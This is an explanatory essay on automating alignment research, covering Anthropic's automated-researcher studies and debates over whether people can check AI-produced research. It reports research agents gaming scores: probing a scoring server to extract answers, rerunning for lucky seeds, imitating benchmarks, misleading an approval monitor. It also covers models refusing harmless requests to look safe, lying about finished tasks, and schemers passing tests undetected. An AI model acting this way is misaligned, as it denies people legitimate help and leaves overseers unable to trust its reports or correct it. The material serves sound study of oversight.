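### Nine agents, five days

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Leike was again a co-author. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

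Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. That took 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent worked in its own isolated workspace and shared a forum and a code store with the others. The agents never saw the correct labels for the training or test data. They could send their predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time.

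People still influenced the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few directions and improved more slowly, although according to Anthropic they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance was counterproductive. In trial runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full training runs, while agents without one first tested their ideas with small experiments.

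Anthropic suggests that enough cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Leike recommended this approach for automated researchers with poor taste. It worked here, but on a problem where every attempt was scored, so a bad idea wasted only the time needed to test it.

### A method the agents found

One of the agents' methods estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is, without access to the correct labels.

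1. Before any training, it asks the student which of two replies is better, using several differently worded prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It records how strongly the student leans each time.
2. For each pair of replies, it notes how confident the teacher was, which way the student leaned on average, how much that lean varied, and whether the two models agreed.
3. From these features it estimates how often the teacher is wrong about pairs of each kind. It has no correct answers to check against, so it chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most likely, given the student's leanings.
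4. It combines the two models' opinions, using Bayes' rule, into a probability that the first reply is better.
5. It trains the student on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. The trained student's opinion should be better than the untrained one's, so the method uses it to estimate the error rates and probabilities again. It goes through this cycle twice.

Here is the fourth step with invented numbers. The student assigns a 70% probability to reply A being better, but the teacher chooses B. On pairs like this one, the teacher chooses B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is therefore (0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 54%. This method teaches the student that the two replies are almost equally likely to be better, whereas ordinary weak-to-strong training would have taught it that B was better.

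The method, a version of a standard statistical technique called expectation–maximisation, scored 0.78. Most of the agents' other methods also combined familiar parts in new ways. Wen and colleagues say that they could still understand the agents' ideas, and that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They found a few of the ideas alien, including one that scored 0.75 by keeping only the training examples whose labels fitted well with the student's internal representation of the text.

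### Trying the methods elsewhere

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they wanted and were in effect using the test data to choose between methods. Results on tasks the agents hadn't worked on are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the best methods to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting only the settings.

The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the best human-tuned result. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were poor on code.

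Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was the expectation–maximisation method above, which had scored well below the best. That method needs the student to have useful leanings before training, and on production data those leanings were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspects that it measured them too crudely, by asking for a one-letter choice. The trial is therefore a poor test of whether the agents' best work carries over to production models, but it is the only such test in the study.

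### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. Others simply wrote tests and ran the code.
- Some trained many copies that differed only in their random starting point and kept the luckiest. In an extreme case, an agent used the lucky copy to train the next batch and repeated the process.
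- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change its prediction on a single test example, leave the rest alone, and see whether the score went up. It did this for the five examples it was least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected, and they used only the chat task for the main search because the other two were so easy to game.

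Researchers often guard against shortcuts by testing a method on data that differs from the data it was developed on. This precaution also failed to catch the tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data, because the harder test problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should try the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

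Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem, but the next study was about faults that models have now. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described AARs that train a model to behave better. A later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a narrower claim that fits the evidence better.

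The ten failures include lying under pressure, flattering the user, obeying instructions hidden in a document, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and seeking power. For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. Five agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours.

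Four other agents first surveyed the published research. An AAR then picked an idea and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. AI monitors compared the paper with the code and rejected anything that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the idea passed, the AAR trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring.

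Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result:

*c* = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (1 − untrained model's score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃. Chen and colleagues chose it because an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the three gaps would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of about 32%, and a method that made no progress on the third would score zero.

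Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents did not know existed. The improvements held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri audits also found less of the bad behaviour in almost every case. The audits are the least biased of these tests, because the researchers used the hidden benchmark to decide which leading method to report.

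### What a good score leaves out

In the study's appendices, the researchers checked how much the score could be trusted. In one run, they gave the agents a single benchmark for hidden instructions instead of several. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two similar benchmarks not used in the run, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. When three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, the winners' improvements hardly carried over to the other tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and using several benchmarks seems to have limited the problem without eliminating it.

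The main runs showed a sign of it too. For two failures, the researchers used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. So the audit detected no improvement between the middle of the leaderboard and the top. Results for hidden instructions were similar. This might be chance, since the researchers audited only four methods for each failure, or small models might have reached the limit of what they can learn in half an hour.

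The evaluator also rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check could only catch drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer worried about losing customers would want a stricter check.

### The comparison with people

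The researchers also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, while the human participants received $150 an hour.

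The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as even. People submitted written plans, which the team carried out without letting them see the results and make changes, whereas the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. The score is a geometric mean, so an idea that is one adjustment away from working can easily score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

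The highest of many noisy scores is also likely to be too high. Suppose all 150 attempts were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, a figure invented for illustration. The top-scoring attempt would then appear roughly eight points better than it was.

The size of the agents' lead over human researchers in the deception results depends on which figures are compared. Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, but the agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. When Anthropic compares best with best, it puts the agents' advantage at 20%.

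For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR idea were similar. A small model that correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia may switch to Sydney if a user offers a tip for that answer. Both methods record the model's answers without such pressure and train it to give the same answers under pressure. This training could instead teach the model to contradict whatever the user says. The AAR's method guards against this with pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model has to agree with the true statement and correct the false one, so it can't succeed by always contradicting the user. The human method had a looser version of the same safeguard.

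That similarity is typical of the study. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, which trains the model on its own unflattering answers. The agents mostly improved people's existing ideas, working very quickly and persistently.

### Do the agents need human direction?

Chen and colleagues tested this by starting 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 from whatever the agents chose. Both sets did about equally well. On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but no longer did after about 20 methods, and their final scores were no better.

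This seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting points helped a great deal. The agents in the two studies worked on different problems, and the August agents could all read the same survey of published work, so they may have needed a hint less. Because of that survey, all of the August agents were drawing on years of human ideas, as the researchers point out, so the experiment tested only whether a person should choose the starting point.

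People had already made the most important choices before any agent began. They decided which failures mattered, chose benchmarks that measured them, and read samples of the models' answers to make sure the tests worked. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published at the end of October, reports an experiment on what people contribute when research agents create new benchmarks. It found that people still play a pivotal part, above all in coming up with ideas. Agents may need little direction once they have a good score to improve, but much more when the score still has to be chosen.

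### Less cheating, or less cheating caught

An AI monitor read the full record of all 1,601 methods in the August study and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. A few cases involved more than one of these. Only one cheating entry reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none is among the methods the study reports.

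The agents had fewer opportunities to cheat than in April, because they never handled the test questions and couldn't run anything without approval. The low rate may therefore be due more to the environment than to the agents. It also depends on what the monitor could detect. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it doesn't expect this to hold for every future model. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current research agents were not good enough at locating the cheating in a piece of research, based on a test called HackBench.

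### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a powerful model improved a much weaker one, but bootstrapping needs weaker models to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had received some initial training on alignment-related examples, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives its products.

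Sonnet 5 could only write or assemble training examples, not invent new training methods. This restriction kept each attempt quick and cheap. A Petri audit covering all ten failures scored the results. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

The researchers had good reason to watch for refusals. In related runs on two larger open models, the agents repeatedly found that a model looks safer if it declines to help. On one of these models, the highest-scoring attempt of the week got 48 on a combined safety measure, but the researchers rejected it for refusing too much. The best attempt that passed every check got 22. The researchers rejected nearly all of the failed attempts on that model for the same reason.

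In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, reaches 72%.

This is the closest anyone has come to a trial run of one round of the bootstrapping loop, and it went well. A weaker model brought a stronger one most of the way to a commercial standard of behaviour in less than three days, using very little data. Published training recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more, and Anthropic calls the winning set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure. The comparison with Anthropic's procedure is generous, because a company's alignment training has to cover far more than ten kinds of failure.

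Several features of the test made it easier than the real thing:

- The two models were very close in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The plan does call for small steps, but this result can't show how large a step would still work.
- Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score that the researchers report, and 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. The score therefore has the same upward bias as the agents' other winning scores.
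- The failures were already known, and people had already built the tools to measure them. Sonnet 5 did the part of the loop in which one generation looks for ways to align the next. It did not have to judge whether the result was safe enough to deploy.
- Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

That last gap could matter a great deal. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) warns that when developers train a generally aligned model hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. This closely matches what the UK's AI Security Institute found in Mythos 5. If just 2,400 examples can produce good behaviour, it is unclear how much later training it would take to undo it. A simple experiment could test this, but Chen and colleagues say they haven't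 done it.

### Other laboratories

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people can direct to complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

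OpenAI expects that such a system could also do alignment research, but it gives no separate figures for alignment. Its figures cover the whole research organisation and mostly measure how much the agents do, not what they discover. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, so OpenAI's intern, like Anthropic's AARs, needs somebody else to define the job. It also often needs help during longer jobs. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

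Pachocki says that OpenAI considers automating alignment research urgent enough to put it ahead of making its models better at mathematics. He also says that every laboratory faces the difficulty that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than other skills. An automated researcher trained this way will probably be best at problems where progress is easy to measure, like those Anthropic chose for its studies.

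Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) describes an automated auditing system that tests whether AI agents will sabotage the work they are given. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs across 17 simulated situations designed to tempt them, and many of these cases came from overeagerness. The system includes an experimental agent that investigates the models' behaviour. Gram uses AI to help find failures, while Anthropic's AARs mostly fix failures that people have already found. A bootstrapping programme would need both, because an AAR can't start work until somebody has built a test.

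### How far this supports the plan

Bootstrapped alignment works only if AIs become able to do alignment research before anyone builds systems too dangerous for existing methods. This has happened for problems where progress can be scored reliably. Agents can do days of competent experimental work, cheaply enough to make trying hundreds of ideas reasonable. This is good evidence for Carlsmith's proposal to automate experimental work first. It also counts against the strongest version of Rogero's claim, that AIs weak enough to be safe can't make meaningful progress, unless "meaningful" excludes every problem on which progress has so far been measurable.

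The plan also requires each generation to be good enough at research to align the next. The Sonnet 5 test supports this for one small step and a known list of faults. A new generation may have new faults, or faults that were too rare in its predecessors for anyone to build a test for them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* proposes training a model on the history of earlier generations to forecast which failures will appear in the next one, but nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work.

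The results provide almost no evidence about scheming, because a schemer could behave well wherever people can score its work. The monitors caught some agents breaking rules to get a better score, which is a different and more visible problem.

Both studies deliberately left out research that has no score, which is where Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail. Anthropic hopes to extend automation to this research indirectly. If the agents discovered a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train AARs on people's imperfect judgements of vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. The AARs might then judge those tasks better than the people who taught them. But the method would have to work on production models, and the one attempt so far did not succeed. Strong models would also have to overcome people's mistakes about alignment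 research as easily as they overcome a half-billion-parameter model's mistakes about chatbot replies.

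## Whether people can check an AI's alignment research

The agents in Anthropic's 2026 studies worked on problems with a score, so people could see which ideas had worked without judging the ideas themselves. For the rest of alignment research, somebody has to read a proposal and decide whether to believe it. Leike's plan relied on judging a proposal being easier than coming up with one. If so, people can supervise researchers who are better than they are, and get more good research by asking for more proposals. Otherwise, an AI helper gives them more proposals, but they can't tell which ones to use.

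### Judging a proposal and producing one

Readers argued at length about whether people can check an AI's alignment research in the forum discussion of Leike's 2022 post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objected that Leike had ignored the main problem with handing this research to AI. He argued that selecting for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer, so evaluation is not easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main difficulty.

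Christiano replied that whether checking is easier than doing the research depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people find it far easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one, even when nobody has stated the problem formally. In some other fields, evaluation depends on complicated judgements and isn't much easier. He put alignment somewhere in the middle, with some strands of research easier to evaluate than others. He also thought Wentworth was conflating the usual worry, that an AI will find it easier to hijack its reward than to do a hard task, with the largely separate question of whether a person can tell good alignment research from bad.

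Wentworth thought the fields where evaluation is easy are those where researchers have found very robust definitions of the things they care about, which he calls "True Names". Even in physics, evaluation gets hard once researchers reach a phenomenon they can't yet define mathematically, and alignment has no such definitions. Christiano answered that robust definitions are also much easier to recognise than to invent, though recognising them may take real work.

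Another participant doubted that people are good at recognition at all. In philosophy and cryptography, people have often accepted informal arguments with hidden flaws. Christiano thought there was "basically no question" that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack on a cipher is easier than devising one. The other participant offered AES, a cipher used worldwide, as a counterexample. Before anyone could judge AES, cryptographers had to learn what kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. Designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth of the effort of acquiring it, and cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure.

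Christiano and his opponent can both be right. Christiano was describing the effort a trained judge needs to assess one more cipher, and his opponent meant the effort of training the judge. Cryptographers have mostly done that training, while alignment researchers are still finding out what a proposal has to withstand. This fits Christiano's own advice that people should also do alignment research by hand, so that they know what to look for.

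The belief that checking is easy also comes partly from computer science. Most computer scientists think that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that NP is defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP doesn't show that checking is easy for other problems. For example, it is easy to write a program that runs forever, but there is no general method for checking whether a given program runs forever.

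A judge can, however, reject any program she can't follow and ask for a simpler one. Leike similarly said in the discussion that accepting a bad proposal matters much more than rejecting a good one, because more computing power can always produce more proposals. He then distinguished two claims. The stronger one is that unaided people won't accept any bad proposals. If that were true, ordinary training on human ratings would be enough for an alignment MVP, but he thought it was probably false. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can produce them.

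In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, and that this makes delegation workable almost everywhere. When Wentworth adopted that one assumption, most of his other views came to match Christiano's.

### Counting the persuasive proposals

One commenter tried to put numbers on the problem. Treat a proposal as a string of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ of the possible strings are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. If an AI picks a promising-looking proposal at random, the chance that it is correct is

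2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰,

or about one in 10³⁰.

Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so getting from persuasive proposals to correct ones takes 100 bits when only one in 2^100 persuasive proposals is correct. Picking the best of a million samples provides at most about 20 bits (log₂ of 1,000,000). Even a perfect judge would have less than one chance in a trillion trillion of finding a correct proposal among a million persuasive ones. A judge who goes by appearance does no better than picking at random, because all the candidates already look good.

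Longer reviews help, but not enough. The commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might fool a reviewer during training, 2²⁰⁰ might still fool Christiano after a month of review, and 2¹⁵⁰ might still fool him after five years. Even then, only about one in a quadrillion of the remaining proposals would be correct, so the reviewer would need 50 more bits of information to find it.

The commenter left open the possibility that the plan could work. The most truthful human researchers reach only a tiny part of the space of persuasive ideas, and most of what they reach is true. An AI that worked as they do would be aligned enough. Further selecting for ideas that look right can't supply the missing bits, so they have to come from the way the AI does its research.

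Christiano thought the count was irrelevant. The same argument would apply to human authors, and would imply that nearly everything people write to look like good alignment research is persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". It would also mean that the reviewer's skill matters very little until the reviewer is close to perfect, whereas he thought that skill determines whether delegating is easier than doing the work oneself. He suggested imagining that the job had gone to sociopathic human researchers. They would find it easier to fool people than to do good work if the review were short, but good work would rapidly become easier if the review were long and well-informed critics were looking for holes.

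Wentworth agreed that they had found the crux. He answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, so they can trust the process that produced a proposal as well as the proposal itself. They can also show that thinking to others, and a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI probably thinks very differently from people, so inventing reasoning that people can follow might be easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

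No real AI picks at random from all persuasive documents, so the count says little about how often one would be right. A simpler calculation shows what each side gets right. Let *q* be the share of an AI's proposals that are sound, *a* the share of sound proposals that reviewers accept, and *b* the share of unsound ones that they accept. Then

P(sound | accepted) = *qa* ÷ (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of proposals are sound and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the rest. An accepted proposal then has a 15% chance of being sound. If longer reviews and better critics cut the acceptance rate for unsound proposals from 5% to 0.1%, that chance rises to 90%, so the reviewer's skill matters a great deal, as Christiano said. But if developers train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts until 90% of its unsound proposals are accepted too, an accepted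 proposal is no more likely to be sound than an unreviewed one, which is Wentworth's objection. Which of them is right about alignment depends on whether training raises the acceptance rate for unsound proposals faster than better reviewing lowers it.

One commenter suggested avoiding the race by having an AI imitate existing alignment research, without rewarding it for pleasing a reviewer. That would remove most of the pressure on *b*. But developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning, and an imitator may not be much better than the researchers it copies.

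### Work on which human judgement is systematically wrong

In the 2022 discussion, people mostly worried about an AI that learns to fool its reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors even from agents that aren't scheming, because both people and agents get some kinds of alignment work wrong without noticing.

They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree about the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but plenty of them are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one, and people judge prose well enough to train an AI to write. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that are hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers tend to make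 the same mistake, hiring more reviewers won't fix it.

An overall safety assessment estimates how likely it is that the next agent is not scheming. Making one requires at least three tasks like this. Researchers have to decide what their measurements show about alignment, combine many uncertain findings into one estimate, and judge which research directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole covers enough.

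Alignment is hard to measure because nobody can safely put a possibly misaligned system somewhere it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, deliberately misaligned models and probes of a network's internals, and then judge how far the results apply to the real system. This makes alignment harder to check than capabilities, where researchers can train a model, test it against a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Even alignment work that looks well defined involves judgement. For example, an agent that automates a search for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

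Scientists have often been wrong for long periods. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Correction by later work is less effective where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, developers might act on an overly optimistic assessment and deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

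Carlsmith, who compares experimental alignment research to biology and physics, is more hopeful because researchers have "rich empirical feedback loops" to help them interpret their results. Researchers do get this feedback from experiments on existing models, where they can find out if a probe for deception works on one model and fails on another. They don't get similar feedback on whether the probe would work on a more capable model that had something to gain by defeating it. Carlsmith's analogy is therefore strongest in the early rounds of bootstrapping, when researchers are studying systems they can misjudge without serious harm.

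### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers make errors too, so the AI's errors are a particular problem for the plan only if people catch fewer of them than they do of human researchers' errors. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this.

Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. If an agent's early papers contain eighty obvious mistakes and twenty subtle ones, and training eliminates the eighty, the papers will look far better but still contain all twenty mistakes that reviewers could miss. Human researchers also want to impress their reviewers, but they haven't been adjusted millions of times to do so.

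Some of the mistakes will also be unlike human ones. An agent might save its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name. A person would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. Models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so an agent's writing style could reveal to the model that it is being tested, and no reviewer would think to check for that.

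The quantity of work makes this worse. More research contains more errors, and people who have to check it quickly will miss a larger share of them. Eventually people may be unable to follow the arguments at all, because the work relies on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns drawn from more data than anyone could read. Human reviewers then couldn't find mistakes however long they took.

Errors also spread once agents invent their own measures of progress. People came up with the measure "performance gap recovered", and the agents then tried to raise it. If an agent invents the next measure and that measure has a subtle flaw, every study that optimises it will have the flaw too.

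Models already misreport their work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will pass off bad work as good under pressure, but they don't show that people fail to notice, because they include only the cases that testers caught. Errors that everyone misses are hard to measure, so the case that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones rests mostly on reasoning about how developers train models, though the point about approval is hard to dispute.

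### Ten favourable studies

An assessment can also be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound. If the studies share an assumption, they can all mislead in the same direction, and anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

In a hypothetical example, ten studies look for signs that a new model is scheming. Each has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. Before the studies, the developers think the two possibilities are equally likely. All ten results are favourable.

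If the studies are independent, each result cuts the odds of scheming versus safety to a third. Ten results lower the odds from 1:1 to (0.3 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰, or 1:59,049, a probability of about 0.002%.

Now suppose the ten studies all assume that the model can't tell when researchers are testing it, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well in every test, so each study comes out favourable with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of ten favourable results from a scheming model is then

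0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035,

and from a safe model it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The chance that the model is scheming is 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.349), or about 9%. The developers who assumed independence have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 5,000, although they read each study correctly.

Doing more of the same research barely helps:

| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance if they share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false |
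|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9% |

After ten studies, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false. One more study of the same quality would lower the chance of scheming to about 3% if it didn't depend on the assumption, while ninety more that did depend on it would leave the chance at 9%. If testing the assumption directly cut the chance that it's false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%. Automated research can easily supply the ninety extra studies, but the developers would gain much more from one that doesn't depend on the assumption.

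In practice, developers don't have a list of the assumptions their evidence shares. Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlations to three sources. Agents share weights, training data and the biases of whatever graded them, human reviewers share blind spots, and a research field shares methods and concepts. Ten papers might all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Groups of papers can also depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. These correlations can change suddenly. If a new model learns gradient hacking, which means deliberately influencing its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside becomes unreliable at once.

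Evidence can also get lost when it is combined, as happened to the evidence against two of the saboteurs in the overall report from Anthropic's auditing tool.

Developers could rely on a few key papers, which are easier to combine, but they would have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an agent. They could also use Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering that maps how one uncertainty depends on another, but engineers can only map the dependencies they have thought of. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest compactification, in which an agent regularly produces a handful of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research and are few enough for people to read. The agent's score depends on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies. But a good score would show only that the new studies matched the old ones, and if the old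 ones shared a false assumption, the new ones might well repeat it.

### Learning on work that people can grade

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to get agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. One is to train them on related tasks that people can grade, counting on their skill and honesty to carry over to the hard-to-supervise ones. For example, developers might want an agent that can design an experiment that tests whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, on the theory that it would have to learn what makes models honest or dishonest.

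The agent learns how models behave in those tests, so if the tests don't measure honesty, it may become very good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers used the substitute because they couldn't grade the final task, so they also can't check directly whether the training carried over to it. They would need either a theory good enough to predict how training generalises or a better way of judging the final task.

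Some people hope that reinforcement learning on more kinds of checkable tasks will produce good judgement everywhere. They can point out that models already write well, though nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably recognise good writing, so models could learn it directly from feedback. Their success at writing is therefore not evidence that they will do well where the feedback is wrong.

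In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer gives a more detailed version of the hopeful view. He is answering an objection from Yudkowsky and Wentworth that he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out". The objection is that if people don't know how to do the research, an AI that learns from their grades will repeat their bad ideas.

Clymer proposes grading how an agent forms its beliefs, not its conclusions. Graders would score whether it changes its mind appropriately in response to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would choose questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how a student loan policy will affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether to legalise guns. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament" of advisers. To decide whether to deploy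 a model, for example, they would have the parliament do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then report an overall answer. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who can't place the stone on the target but can help it keep gliding the right way.

As in his test for deference, he would withhold recent work from the training data, in this case everything after 2020, and see whether the agents made superhuman forecasts and rediscovered the main results in major research fields. This is a good test of ability in subjects where the answers are now known. It is less informative about questions that are still open, such as how a much more capable AI would behave.

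Clymer says the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned from the start. An agent that wants approval will seem to seek the truth while that gets good grades, then stop once the work becomes too hard to grade. One commenter added that the agents mustn't be able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, or they could be honest only on the second kind. Hiding the difference might mean withholding so much knowledge that the agents would be useless for a lot of research.

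Another commenter thought Clymer had misunderstood the complaint about "slop", which critics use to mean work with subtle faults that is hard to distinguish from good work, rather than work that is obviously bad. An example is computer code that takes longer to fix than it would have taken to write. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle faults would find them, to the extent that people can identify the faults during training. But the dispute is about whether people can identify them. His method should help with mistakes that experts can find given time, but much less with mistakes that experts make themselves.

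Here too, Clymer asks only that the agents do better than people would, while Bowkis and colleagues want a calibrated estimate of risk. An adviser could be less overconfident than the developers but still overconfident enough to recommend deploying a dangerous model.

### Breaking the judgement into parts

The other remedy is scalable oversight. The simplest steps are to choose and train reviewers carefully, make agents point out the important decisions in their work, and organise experts into structured rounds of criticism. Bowkis and colleagues think these steps would help but wouldn't be enough, because human judgement is too limited. The more ambitious methods break a judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably.

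Suppose one AI in a debate defends a proof with a thousand steps. The judge can't check them all, but the opposing AI only has to identify one false step. If the defender insists that the step is correct, the two can argue over its details until they reach a point the judge can check, and the judge's ruling on that point settles the debate. In principle, this lets a person supervise much longer arguments than they could read, and it gives each AI a reason to expose the other's errors.

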